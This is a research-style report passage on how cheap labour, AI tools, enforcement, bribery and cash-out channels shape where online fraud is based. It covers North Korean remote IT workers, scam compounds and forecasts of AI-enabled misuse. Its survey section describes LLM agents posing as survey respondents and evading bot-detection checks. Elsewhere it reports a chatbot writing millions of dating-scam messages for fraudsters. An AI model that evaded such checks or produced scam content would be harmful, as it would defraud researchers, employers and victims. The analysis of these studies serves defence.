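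North Korea has thousands of these workers, who operate in teams of four or five from countries such as China, Russia and Nigeria, according to Fortune (2025). A defector said that each had to earn $10,000 a month. The UN estimates that the scheme has brought in $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018. The US Treasury puts the total for 2024 at nearly $800 million, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. If every worker earned exactly the quota, it would take about 6,700 workers to earn $800 million in a year, and between 2,100 and 5,000 to earn the amounts in the UN's range.

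Court cases show that some of the money goes to Americans. The workers need an American address where an employer can send a laptop, so they pay Americans to keep the machines at home, in what investigators call laptop farms. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes the largest case here, in which the group used the identities of at least 80 Americans. The department described two smaller cases in May 2026, and *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports on a case that prosecutors brought in October.

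| Case | US employers | Revenue | Revenue per employer | Paid to American helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | over 100 | over $5 million | about $50,000 | nearly $700,000 (14%) |
| Erick Prince | over 64 | $943,069 | about $14,700 | $89,000 (9%), Prince only |
| Matthew Knoot | at least 4 | over $250,000 | about $62,500 | $15,100 (6%) |
| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena (charged) | about 70 | over $3 million | about $43,000 | not stated |

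Most of these jobs probably ended within months or were part-time, since a full-time programmer in the United States usually earns far more than $50,000 a year. At these averages, a worker with a $120,000 annual quota would need two to eight jobs a year, so anything that makes it easier to find a job or hold several at once is valuable.

Anthropic (2025), the developer of Claude, examined Claude accounts that it linked to the scheme. About 90% of the activity was programming, and the other 10% was interview preparation. Roughly 80% of use was consistent with the user already having a job. North Korea used to train these workers for years at its best universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic believes that AI has removed this limit, because the users seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without help.

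That conclusion may be too strong. Anthropic sees only what people ask Claude, and competent programmers also ask for code. But Anthropic's simulated examples include a user who asks how to use Outlook and another who doesn't understand a smiley in a colleague's message. If real users asked such things, they needed help with far more than code.

AI can also answer questions during the interview. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, describes an applicant who claimed to live in Florida and applied to Nisos, a firm that investigates this kind of fraud. The applicant's eyes moved as if reading, and the interviewers concluded that an AI tool was supplying the answers. They asked how a hurricane they had invented had affected the applicant's home, and the applicant reported minor rain and wind. Nisos then sent a laptop to the address it was given. The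 laptop's camera showed a closet full of other computers, and about 20 of the roughly 40 devices on the network were in use.

As with the Facebook pages, the same help opens these jobs to people in other low-wage countries who have worse alternatives. But employers can use the same models. If a model can do most of a routine programming job, companies will eventually pay less for that job, and the reward for faking a location will shrink with the salary.

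AI can't sign for a laptop, so these schemes need helpers, who take a serious risk for modest pay. Knoot's $15,100 is less than three months of the average American wage in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Kejia Wang got nine years. These helpers also kept a much smaller share than the 50–60% that Outlier account owners keep, perhaps because most of them supplied an address rather than their own identity. Other people sell the identities. One Ukrainian broker sold stolen identities that North Koreans used at 40 companies, and he agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*.

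These jobs did much more harm than the Kenyan taskers' arrangement, though they resemble it a little in that the employers got some work for their money. Knoot's four employers spent over $500,000 on checking and repairing their systems, twice what they had paid in wages. The conspirators reported most of those wages to the tax authorities in the name of the man whose identity they had stolen. In the Wang case, somebody overseas took export-controlled files from a defence contractor.

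### Surveys that pay American rates

Researchers and companies pay people a dollar or two to fill in online surveys, typically too little to interest most Americans but enough to attract people in poorer countries. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) paid $1 for a survey that took people 8.2 minutes on average, or about $7.30 an hour. That is less than a quarter of the average American wage in 2023 and nearly four times the average Philippine wage.

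Much of the bad data in past surveys came from people abroad. Leib Litman, co-founder of the survey-participant company CloudResearch, ran studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk between 2018 and 2023. Participants with a history of poor answers saw pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant (brinjal in India). They gave the Indian name 96% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Litman also found people trading Mechanical Turk accounts on Facebook.

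Software can now pose as a survey respondent too. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes on an invented person's age, income and politics and answers accordingly. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents. A typical survey cost about 5 cents to complete and paid $1.50, a margin of about 97%.

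If that survey takes a person 8.2 minutes, the threshold wage is 37 cents an hour, almost exactly what someone on $3 a day earns. The program would be cheaper than nearly any human respondent. A reward meant for Americans is large compared with the program's cost, just as it is compared with a low-wage worker's usual pay.

Westwood generated most of the test answers without the part of the software that imitates a person typing and moving a mouse, so the 99.8% measures how good the answers are, not whether a website would notice the program. Zhang and colleagues found that typing patterns were the best way to catch AI. They ran a survey with 12 tests for AI on seven platforms and in person with 211 people, then kept the five tests that worked best. Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On the platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical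 Turk, though some of those failures may come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

Independent experts also built six programs to beat the survey without seeing it, and the tests caught them every time. A seventh program, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey. At that price the threshold wage is about $46 an hour, so a fraudster would pay less to hire an average American.

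That protection depends on the price of AI. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out that the cost of such programs is falling quickly. At Epoch AI's rate of a 13-fold drop a year, a cost of $6.23 would fall to the $1 reward in under nine months. At the 40% a year that Zhu found for list prices, the same fall would take about three and a half years.

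Researchers disagree about how much of this fraud already happens. Litman still considers people a bigger problem than machines. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account alive on a platform that tracks its users over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the low failure rate on Prolific supports their point. The distinction between people and machines may also matter less than these researchers suggest. When a person helped one commercial AI agent through the survey, a third of its attempts passed every test. A worker abroad who used AI to finish in three minutes instead of 8.2 would make $20 an hour if there were enough surveys to fill the time.

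### Who pays for the remedies

Identity checks are the most common remedy. Outlier says that every worker must pass one and that it watches for suspicious behaviour afterwards. The monitoring seems to have some effect, since a man who said he managed a team of Kenyan taskers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. A check at sign-up is weaker, because someone can pass it and then willingly hand over the account, as with the credentials in proof-of-personhood schemes. Westwood makes the same objection to checking identities before a survey, and adds that many people won't want to give their name when answering questions on sensitive subjects.

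Blocking whole countries hurts honest workers more than dishonest ones. The Kenyan taskers all told AlgorithmWatch that they could get around location blocks, so a block mainly removes the people who are unwilling to lie. It also increases the gain from lying. A Kenyan who can earn $5 an hour openly gains $9 by working on a borrowed account for $14, but one who is shut out gains the full $14 for any hour that would otherwise go unpaid.

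Stricter tests have a similar drawback. Westwood warns that harder language and logic questions will also screen out people with less schooling and those whose first language isn't English. Tchernichovski and Jacoby favour physical evidence, such as video or eye tracking, because it is expensive to fake. They acknowledge that undocumented workers, political minorities and people outside rich Western countries are the most likely to refuse to provide it. A survey that keeps out impostors this way could lose people whom online research made easier to reach.

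Prosecuting the helpers in rich countries doesn't harm honest foreign workers. By May 2026 American courts had sentenced eight laptop farmers in five months. In October the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people and searches of more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Prosecutions raise the price of an American address, which AI doesn't lower. They would do less to stop people in Spain from lending accounts to taskers, because each case involves little money and the police would need the platform's help to find it.

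Platforms could also narrow the pay gap. If taskers get 40–50% of an account's earnings, a platform that paid local workers half the rich-country rate would remove most of the reason to share an account. For a task that pays $35 an hour in Canada, that would mean paying Kenyans $17.50. Buying an account would still pay more, but buyers risk getting nothing or losing the account within days. A platform might respond to the higher rate by hiring fewer Kenyans, and those it stopped hiring would have as much reason as before to use a Canadian's account.

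## Where online fraud is based, and how much wages explain

Some of the leading sources of online fraud are rich countries, and most of the poorest countries produce little of it, so low wages alone don't decide where fraudsters set up. Wages influence the choice, but so do other costs, some of which vary even more from place to place.

### A ranking by investigators

Fraudsters often route their attacks through other people's computers abroad. Technical records therefore show where an attack seemed to come from, and court records cover only the people whom the police caught. Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, asked investigators instead. Their 92 participants tracked cybercriminals for a living and had at least five years' experience. In 2021 each participant could name up to five countries as the main sources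 of each of five kinds of cybercrime. They then rated those countries from 1 to 10 for the impact of the crimes and for the criminals' professionalism and technical skill. A country's score for one kind of crime is:

score = average rating × share of experts who named the country × 10

If half the experts name a country and rate it 8 out of 10 on average, it scores 40. A score can't exceed the percentage of experts who named the country, so at least 82% must have named Russia for technical services, such as selling malicious software, and at least 52% must have named Nigeria for scams.

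The next table lists the ten countries with the highest overall scores, which combine all five kinds of crime. The last column gives GDP per person in 2021, rounded to the nearest $1,000. These figures come from the World Bank, except North Korea's, which is a UN estimate.

| Country | Overall score | Highest-scoring kind of crime | Score for scams | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 58.4 | Technical services (82.2) | 21.7 | $13,000 |
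| Ukraine | 36.4 | Technical services (53.0) | 11.2 | $5,000 |
| China | 27.9 | Technical services (40.2) | 15.8 | $13,000 |
| United States | 25.0 | Data and identity theft (30.4) | 22.7 | $71,000 |
| Nigeria | 21.3 | Scams (52.2) | 52.2 | $2,000 |
| Romania | 14.8 | Data and identity theft (22.5) | 13.2 | $15,000 |
| North Korea | 10.6 | Attacks and extortion (25.3) | 2.2 | under $1,000 |
| United Kingdom | 9.0 | Cash-out (21.6) | 7.9 | $47,000 |
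| Brazil | 8.9 | Technical services (13.7) | 7.3 | $8,000 |
| India | 6.1 | Scams (12.8) | 12.8 | $2,000 |

A country's income is a poor guide to its place in the overall ranking. This is unsurprising for hacking, which needs rare skills, but wages should matter more for scams, where most of the labour is conversation. Some of the scores fit that expectation. Nigeria scores highest for scams, and Ghana and South Africa, 13th and 14th overall, score higher for scams than for any other category. But the United States has the second-highest scam score, and India's is only a quarter of Nigeria's, even though India has a similar income per person, many English speakers and more than six times the population.

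The questionnaire may explain part of that gap. Its examples of scams were advance-fee fraud (the stolen-fortune emails that Herley studied), email scams against businesses and fake online auctions. It did not mention technical support calls, which come mostly from India.

The poorest countries are nearly absent from the top 15. The only low-income country there is North Korea, whose government sends people out to earn money online. Experts named 97 countries and left out about 100. Low average pay is of little use to a fraudster where few people both have a reliable internet connection and know the victim's language.

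The survey was in English, and its participants included 39 people from Europe and 27 from North America, but only 11 from the Asia-Pacific region and eight from Africa. Neither Cambodia nor Myanmar made the top 15.

### Newer figures

Estimates of takings put much of the scam industry in the region those experts overlooked. *Crime Justice Trends* (2026), from the UN research institute UNICRI, cites estimates that scam operations take about $64 billion a year worldwide, of which more than $43.8 billion goes to the Mekong region. The $64 billion figure may be older than the report, because the Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* quotes it from a 2024 study by the United States Institute of Peace.

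These sums suggest that wages matter little to the biggest operators. The estimated takings of $43.8 billion come to $146,000 for each of the roughly 300,000 people in the region's compounds. The young Indonesian in the earlier example was supposed to earn $800 a month, or $9,600 a year, which is under 7% of that. Even if the estimate is three times too high, his pay would be only a fifth of the takings per person. Operators who take this much can choose a country for reasons other than wages.

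Other recent measures do not show where fraudsters live. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* mapped the internet addresses that cybercriminals use and found most of them in high-income regions and the fewest in lower-middle-income ones. Criminals rent or hijack computers in places that have many good ones, so the map shows where those computers are.

The *Global Organized Crime Index Continental Overview Europe* (2026), by the organised crime research group GI-TOC, ranks Europe first in the world for cyber-dependent crime, meaning crime that needs a computer, such as hacking. Europe also scores highest for its ability to resist organised crime. Neither low pay nor weak institutions can easily explain its cyber-dependent crime ranking, although attacks on Europeans by people elsewhere may raise its score for that crime.

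### Skilled people with few good jobs

A more refined version of the wage explanation is based on pay relative to skill. People who can program or speak good English, but can't find a job that uses these skills, earn little from legal work for their level of skill. Fraud would then flourish in middle-income countries with good schools and few good jobs, which fits the high rankings of Russia, Ukraine and Romania. Bruce and colleagues suggest using their index to test whether education, corruption and other national traits are linked to cybercrime, but they haven't done so yet.

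Cho (2016), in *A Crime 2.0*, did a related test on up to 28 European countries. Cho measured skill by the share of people who had ever built a website, and the strength of the law by an index that runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. Countries with more skilled people had more cybercrime, but the link was weaker where the law was stronger, and it disappeared at a score of about 2, roughly Finland's level. Since the model is a straight line, this gives

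effect of skills = b × (1 − R ÷ 2)

where R is the country's score and b is the effect at a score of zero. Extra skills therefore add three times as much cybercrime in a country that scores −1 as in one that scores +1.

This test is weak because Cho counted victims of cybercrime rather than perpetrators. Cho argues that criminals do much of the work locally because it takes local languages and knowledge. That may have been reasonable for spam and card fraud, but it doesn't hold for a foreign call centre with victims in Ohio. One of the six problems in the data, children seeing unsuitable websites, also has little to do with fraud.

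Call centres provide more direct evidence. In *A World of Deceit*, Amerhauser and Goodwin (2026) studied scam centres for GI-TOC through interviews and case studies on several continents. They found that India, Ukraine, Georgia and the Dominican Republic all had a boom in lawful call centres, which left many people trained to handle calls in foreign languages. Lawful call centres also give these workers a better alternative to fraud, so fraudsters have to offer more to recruit them.

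Scammers often earn more than the local average wage. Those in Georgia may earn much more, and some in Nigeria keep up to 40% of what they take, though Amerhauser and Goodwin consider that share exceptional. At 40%, a $290 payment would earn the scammer $116, which was more than the average Filipino employee made in a week in 2023. Good scammers are evidently scarce enough to earn far more than they could in other work. An employer who moves to a poorer country will therefore save less than the difference in average wages.

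### Buying protection

Bribing the police replaces a fraudster's risk of punishment with an expense. Amerhauser and Goodwin heard of scam centres in Ukraine paying $10,000 to $15,000 a month for police to leave them alone or warn them of raids.

For a centre with 50 staff, the bribe comes to $200 to $300 per worker a month, close to the average monthly wage in the Philippines ($316 in 2023). Moving those 50 jobs from Thailand to the Philippines would save about $8,000 a month at average wages, which is less than the bribe. If a centre with 500 staff paid the same bribe, it would come to only $20 to $30 per worker, although officials may well charge large centres more.

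In some places officials are partners in the business. Georgian interviewees told GI-TOC that "every call centre that operates in Georgia has a roof", meaning a protector, and most thought that corrupt officials had helped set up the centres. In one Georgian case the defendants paid fines totalling €5 million and went free. In Colombian prisons, senior guards take about half the profit from scams that inmates run.

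GI-TOC's *Global Organized Crime Index 2025* rates corrupt officials and politicians as the most influential type of criminal actor worldwide. Amerhauser and Goodwin use each country's score for such officials as a rough guide to where scam centres might go next. But many countries with corrupt police also have low wages, so it is hard to tell from a map of scam centres how much each factor explains. Small operations may not need protection in advance. Members of one Nigerian group said they hide well and pay the police only when caught.

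### Existing networks

History may also help explain Nigeria's large lead over India. Groups that grew out of student fraternities at Nigerian universities now run scams through small cells in South Africa, where wages are higher. Federico Varese, who co-wrote the cybercrime index, argues in the University of Oxford's *World-first "Cybercrime Index" ranks countries by cybercrime threat level* that cybercrime is rooted in particular places, much like older forms of organised crime. Newcomers there can learn the trade and find people to trust.

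Fraud networks can also spread abroad. By 2017 the Chinese government said it had identified scam operations by Chinese and Taiwanese nationals in at least 40 countries, according to Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief Special Issue* (2026). Most of those outside South-East Asia were outposts under a single leadership team, whereas in the compounds a landlord rents space to many groups. The groups brought their own staff and mainly defrauded Chinese speakers back home, so local wages could hardly have attracted them.

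Networks probably matter less than they used to. Le reports that someone opening a scam centre once had to know how to launder money, steal account details and build a team from nothing. Chinese businesses on the messaging app Telegram now sell laundering, victim data and scripts to anyone.

### Getting the money out

A fraudster also needs a way to collect payment. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed purchases of goods advertised by spam, from the email to the payment. The spam involved millions of messages and thousands of websites, but they found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the drugs, software and fake designer goods. A seller who lost one of those banks would have struggled to replace it.

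*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) extended this idea to the whole underground economy. It separates activities that take money from victims from the services that support them. A seller of fake handbags on Twitter, for example, buys accounts from someone who buys CAPTCHA answers and foreign SIM cards. Other suppliers host the shop, process the card payment and ship the bag. If a supplier fails and has no substitute, the sale falls through. Thomas and colleagues urge defenders to attack the weakest supplier instead of only protecting users, though they say it is unclear how many criminals buy services this way.

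Fraudsters now have more ways to collect money than the spammers had. Besides mule accounts, cryptocurrency, gift cards and couriers, Amerhauser and Goodwin describe gambling sites and, in South-East Asia, "gateway" companies that connect scam groups with launderers for a fee. Mule accounts are cheap. One man in Türkiye rented his out for about $180, and people in Thailand sell access to theirs for as little as $15. In Colombia, recruits open accounts in exchange for about 10% of the profits, and the money rarely stays in an account for more than five minutes.

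Ways to cash out may be the scarcest thing a scam group needs. Amerhauser and Goodwin found little friction between rival groups except over payment channels and laundering. If workers or victims were hard to find, groups would presumably fight over them too.

Cash-out explains less about where the callers are based, because a group in Myanmar can hire people in the victim's country to collect the money. This may be why the United Kingdom, a rich country with a large financial sector, scored higher for cash-out than for anything else. Some of the experts weren't sure whether to name the country where criminals organise the laundering or the one where they withdraw the money.

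Authorities have begun to act against these services. Britain has sanctioned a Cambodian compound and cryptocurrency marketplaces linked to it, according to Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief* (2026). *Japan Police to Share Scam Account Data with Financial Firms* (2026) reports that Japanese police plan to give financial firms data on accounts used in scams. Given the five minutes in Colombia, such data will help most if banks receive it before the next victim pays.

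### Where operators went after the raids

Cambodia's crackdown on scam compounds, which began in July 2025, is something like an experiment. The raids made one low-wage country riskier for scam operators, so what they do next should show what they were looking for in a location.

By early 2026 Cambodia's government had reportedly acted against 190 suspected sites and sent Chen Zhi, head of the Prince Group conglomerate, to China, according to Humanity Research Consultancy. Officials said more than 210,000 foreigners linked to scams had left since mid-2025. In August the government announced that no compounds remained, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026).

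But many operators seem to have stayed. Amnesty International identified 86 compounds in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, and saw signs that they were splitting into smaller sites, some in residential areas (The Straits Times, *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says*, 2026). The authorities had intervened at only 24 of the 86 (AsiaOne, *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns*, 2026). Part of the increase may come from a more thorough search. But operators who can move to a nearby hotel or apartment have little reason to leave a country where they already know whom to pay.

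Le lists the places where other operators went or reopened. Myanmar, Pakistan, Timor-Leste, Nigeria and Madagascar have lower incomes per person than Cambodia, while Vietnam, Sri Lanka, Georgia and Croatia have higher ones. Some of the moves to poorer countries may have little to do with wages there. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst, says scam operations often relocate to their workers' home countries. In Madagascar, Chinese bosses recruited Ugandans who had returned from South-East Asia in debt.

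A case in Vietnam is the clearest evidence against the wage explanation. In October 2026 police in Thanh Hoa province charged 88 foreigners who had run romance scams from a rented hotel since June, with equipment brought from Cambodia. Most were Chinese and 28 were Indian. To avoid attention, the group did not hire Vietnamese staff or target Vietnamese victims, so local wages did not affect its costs. The group took nearly $2 million in under five months, about $22,000 per person charged.

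Weak enforcement matches where the groups moved better, but only loosely. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for suspected cybercrime in the first months of 2026. Officials and researchers there attributed the influx to easy visas, good telecoms and relatively weak policing of cybercrime. A UN report described in Fortune also found Asian syndicates moving into remote areas with lax law enforcement. But Vietnam caught the hotel group within months.

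Arrests also give a biased picture of where operators go, because a country whose police don't look for scam centres will report none. Humanity Research Consultancy raises this problem for several countries that had known operations before the pandemic but no known ones after 2020. The groups may have left because enforcement was strong, or they may still be there undetected because it is weak.

### Language and the case of Japan

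Language has protected some people from online fraud. English speakers live in both rich and poor countries, so a fraudster can hire low-wage workers who speak the victim's language. But nearly all fluent Japanese speakers live in Japan, where wages are high, so workers who can defraud people in Japanese cost more.

Suppose a fluent speaker costs $15 an hour. The month-long scam in the earlier example, which takes $5,000 from each victim, would then break even if 1.8% of targets paid. If a worker on $3 an hour used translation software instead, the share would fall to about 0.4%. Many frauds against Japanese people could become profitable as a result.

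Japanese police put losses to internet-enabled fraud at about ¥175.5 billion in the first half of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Japan ransomware attacks hit record in first half of 2026*. In Tokyo, losses to what the police call special fraud rose 46% to ¥34.4 billion, and The Tokyo Reporter's *Tokyo fraud losses surge 46% to staggering ¥34.4 billion* (2026) connects the rise to scams on social media, where translated text would help fraudsters most. The losses that Americans reported to the FBI grew by 26% in 2025. We would expect losses to rise faster in Japan if the language barrier were falling, but the Japanese and American figures cover different periods and use different definitions, and a single year's growth can't show when the rise began.

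Japan's losses have other possible causes. Scammers posing as police officers have persuaded people to buy and hand over ¥5.8 billion worth of gold while gold prices were soaring (The Tokyo Reporter, *Fake cops swindle ¥5.8 billion in gold bullion*). Someone in Japan has to collect the gold. Many recruits for such work answer social media adverts for "dark part-time jobs", which offer quick money for criminal errands. The police plan to classify these posts as illegal (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan police to crack down on fraud-linked social media posts*, 2026). Cheap translation isn't needed to explain a fraud in which Japanese speakers recruit other Japanese speakers.

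The Vietnamese hotel case is a small piece of evidence that fraud groups use translation software. The group's targets included people in Japan and South Korea, yet the 88 foreigners came only from China, India, Cambodia, Malaysia and Myanmar. Some of them may have spoken Japanese, but software would be a simpler explanation for how they targeted people in six countries.

People in poorer countries never had this protection, because the low-paid workers nearby speak their language. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024), which covered 12 countries, found that people in the poorer ones lost money to scams more often. It also cites an industry estimate that Kenya, Vietnam, Thailand and Brazil each lost more than 3% of GDP to scams. Weaker consumer protection may also contribute.

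Machine translation had not replaced fluent speakers when Amerhauser and Goodwin did their research in 2025. Ukrainian centres were looking for speakers of German, Italian, Czech and Slovak, and Turkish groups hired people who had lived in Germany. One Russian-language advert was for speakers of 12 languages, including Japanese, and offered them housing anywhere in Europe.

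## Three forecasts of where misuse will concentrate

AI has made some parts of fraud much cheaper and left others almost unchanged, so the costs that most influence where fraudsters work may change. Forecasts differ over which costs will matter most. Under the levelling forecast, location will stop mattering because AI will cost less than even the lowest-paid workers. Under the amplifying forecast, misuse will grow fastest in poorer countries, where AI gives people abilities they lacked. Under the bottleneck forecast, misuse will concentrate wherever fraudsters can most easily get accounts, audiences, trust and a way to cash out. Few authors hold any of these views in exactly this form, but several come close.

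### Levelling: location stops mattering

1. An AI model costs about the same in every country.
2. Models will soon do the work of fraud for less than the lowest wage anyone accepts.
3. Cheap labour was what kept fraud in poor countries.

Conclusion: fraud will stop favouring poor countries, or any other kind.

Frank on Fraud's January 2026 blog post *Fully automated scam compound* is the forecast closest to this topic. The blogger argued that traditional compounds spend heavily on property, guards, food and bribes, while an automated one has almost no overheads. Trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model, but the blogger expected that to change, possibly in 2026.

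Gressel and colleagues also point out that scripted chat, which occupied 87% of the staff in the division they studied, is repetitive and already in text. Teams hand victims from one stage to the next, so software could take over one stage without disturbing the others. The researchers think language models may eventually become the only way to sustain such scams at scale. Labour matters outside the compounds too, and *Crime is boring* describes how cybercrime groups outsource tedious upkeep to badly paid contractors.

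Model prices vary little between countries, but not everyone can buy directly. Although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operators there who got access through resellers that hid the operators' location. Any extra cost is probably small compared with a 17-to-1 wage gap, and fraudsters can also download free models.

For text, models already undercut the lowest wages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of writing a personalised phishing email at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. A person who took five minutes per email would have to earn under 5 cents an hour to match that. In romance chat, the cheapest model saves money if the worker it replaces costs more than about 13 cents an hour, and a trafficked worker costs an estimated $1.27. An automated call, however, costs 5 cents a minute, so it saves money only if the caller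 it replaces earns more than $3 an hour. For live video, recruiters still offer workers $11 to $14 an hour.

The blogger's date looks too early. *Scam compounds hiring "AI models" to seal the deal* (Malwarebytes, March 2026) described adverts for people to make about 100 live video calls a day for operations in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* (Scherling, August 2026) reported that trafficked workers were still working up to 19 hours a day. Operators who have already paid for their workers have less reason to switch to AI, so the prediction could still come true later.

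The claim about cheap labour is the weakest part of the argument. In the cybercrime index, the United States had the second-highest score for scams, and most of the poorest countries did not appear. The group that ran romance scams from a Vietnamese hotel hired no local staff.

Even if wages had once decided where frauds were run, location could still matter after they stopped doing so. In the earlier example, moving 50 call-centre jobs from Thailand to the Philippines saved less each month than police protection could cost. If software took over 87% of those jobs, the saving would fall from about $8,000 to about $1,000, and the operator would choose a country for its police rather than its wages. It is more plausible that fraud would level out across countries among groups small enough to need no protection. Two people with a laptop can hide in a flat in Manchester about as easily as in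 one in Manila, although they would lose far more income if they were imprisoned in Manchester.

### Amplifying: poorer countries gain most

1. AI gives the most help to people whose language or skills were holding them back.
2. Modest takings attract people with poor legal alternatives.
3. Many of these people live in poorer countries that have good internet access and too few good jobs.

Conclusion: misuse will grow fastest in those countries.

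Anthropic makes the strongest case for the first step, though its evidence concerns hacking. Its investigators found lone operators running attacks on several victims at once, which a year earlier would have taken many specialists. C4ADS (2026) found that AI tools, including translation software, let scam compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines operate across the world. Supporters of this view can also cite the man in Pakistan who made a living from a British Facebook page with poor English, and the North Korean IT workers who seemed to rely on AI for professional English.

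The best contrary evidence comes from criminals' conversations. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) read 3,202 threads sampled from a collection of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and chat channels. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because they couldn't tell which part of the code was broken or what to ask for next. People who could already program saved some time. Most beginners had never needed to program, since they could buy or copy ready-made scripts.

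The forecasts differ partly because the studies observed different people. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. Hughes and colleagues studied low-level forums, where successful criminals have little reason to share what works, and say their data offer little insight into professional fraud. When they added data up to July 2026, they found many more forum users coding with Claude, but beginners were still complaining. The evidence that AI removes a language barrier is therefore much better than the evidence that it removes a technical one. Hughes and colleagues suggest that better translation could widen the markets for both workers and victims, which are now divided by language.

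Cheap language skills from AI also undermine part of the conclusion. CSIS's *Cyber Scamming Goes Global* reports that traffickers target job hunters with technical or language skills, usually through fake adverts for customer service or IT jobs. If a model supplies the English, operators need fewer such people, and countries with many underpaid graduates lose an advantage over countries with fewer. Misuse might then grow fastest in places with good connections and low pay, whether or not people there are well educated.

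The claim that modest earnings attract people with few alternatives has more support. Hughes and colleagues found forum users making a few hundred dollars a week from schemes such as AI-written e-books. An income of $300 a week is about $1,300 a month, four times the average Philippine wage and a quarter of the American one. People with only poorly paid alternatives are more willing to try such schemes, but many still fail. One forum user guessed that if 5,000 people copied a scheme based on an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail. Other users combined fraud with low-paid manual work.

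### Where people use AI

People in poorer countries still use AI less. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in early 2026. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. iAfrica gives Microsoft's figures for South Africa (23.1%), Egypt (14.8%) and Nigeria (10.1%). According to Microsoft, the shares in late 2025 were 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South. Reframed's *Microsoft says South Africa’s AI adoption is growing* reports that the Global North's share then rose to 27.5% in one quarter.

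Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person tends to use Claude 0.7% more, relative to its working-age population. If that relationship held exactly, Americans would use Claude about 12 times as much as Nigerians. In Microsoft's figures, which also cover other products, the American share is only three times the Nigerian one.

These averages are weak evidence against the amplifying forecast, because fraud needs few people, and a tenth of Nigeria's working-age population is more than ten million. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reports that people in lower-income countries use Claude more for automation, while people in richer ones use it more to assist their own work. Automation can replace a scammer's labour. But coursework makes up the largest share of Claude use in the poorest countries, according to Anthropic (2026), so some of that automation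 may be homework.

### Where AI companies find misuse

AI companies have traced many of the scams they found to poorer countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, with likely origins including China, Cambodia and the Philippines. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia, using both a chatbot and manual prompts.

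This list fits the amplifying forecast, but most of these countries had large fraud industries before language models existed. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI says the groups it banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working, not building new ones around it. The list may therefore show where fraud was already common.

The largest case with usable numbers is a studio Anthropic found in China, which ran more than 20 dating apps for American users and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages under more than 4,700 invented identities. At about 13 seconds a message, the rate assumed earlier for compound workers, the same output would have taken about 42 people working 14-hour shifts every day. The studio still recruited one real person for every three invented ones, mainly for live video calls and for following users on social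 media.

Detection distorts any comparison between countries. Suppose two countries each have 100 scam operations. If a company finds 10% of them in one country and 2% in the other, its report will list ten cases and two. Several things could cause such a difference:

- OpenAI found the Cambodian network it reported in July 2026 through a lead from WhatsApp, so scams on platforms that share leads are more likely to appear.
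- Anthropic bars users in some countries, so someone in China breaks its rules simply by logging in, before committing any fraud.
- Nobody outside can monitor a model on the fraudster's own computer. According to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*, free DeepSeek models have been spreading in Africa, Russia and Iran, where American companies would miss that misuse.
- Groups often use several models and platforms, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, so each company sees only a part of what they do.

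A case in one of these reports is good evidence that misuse happens in a country, but the number of cases is not a reliable measure of how much misuse there is.

### Bottlenecks: misuse follows the scarce inputs

1. Accounts, attention, trust and cash-out limit how much a fraud can earn.
2. AI barely makes them cheaper.
3. They are easier to get in some places than in others.

Conclusion: misuse will gather where they are easy to get.

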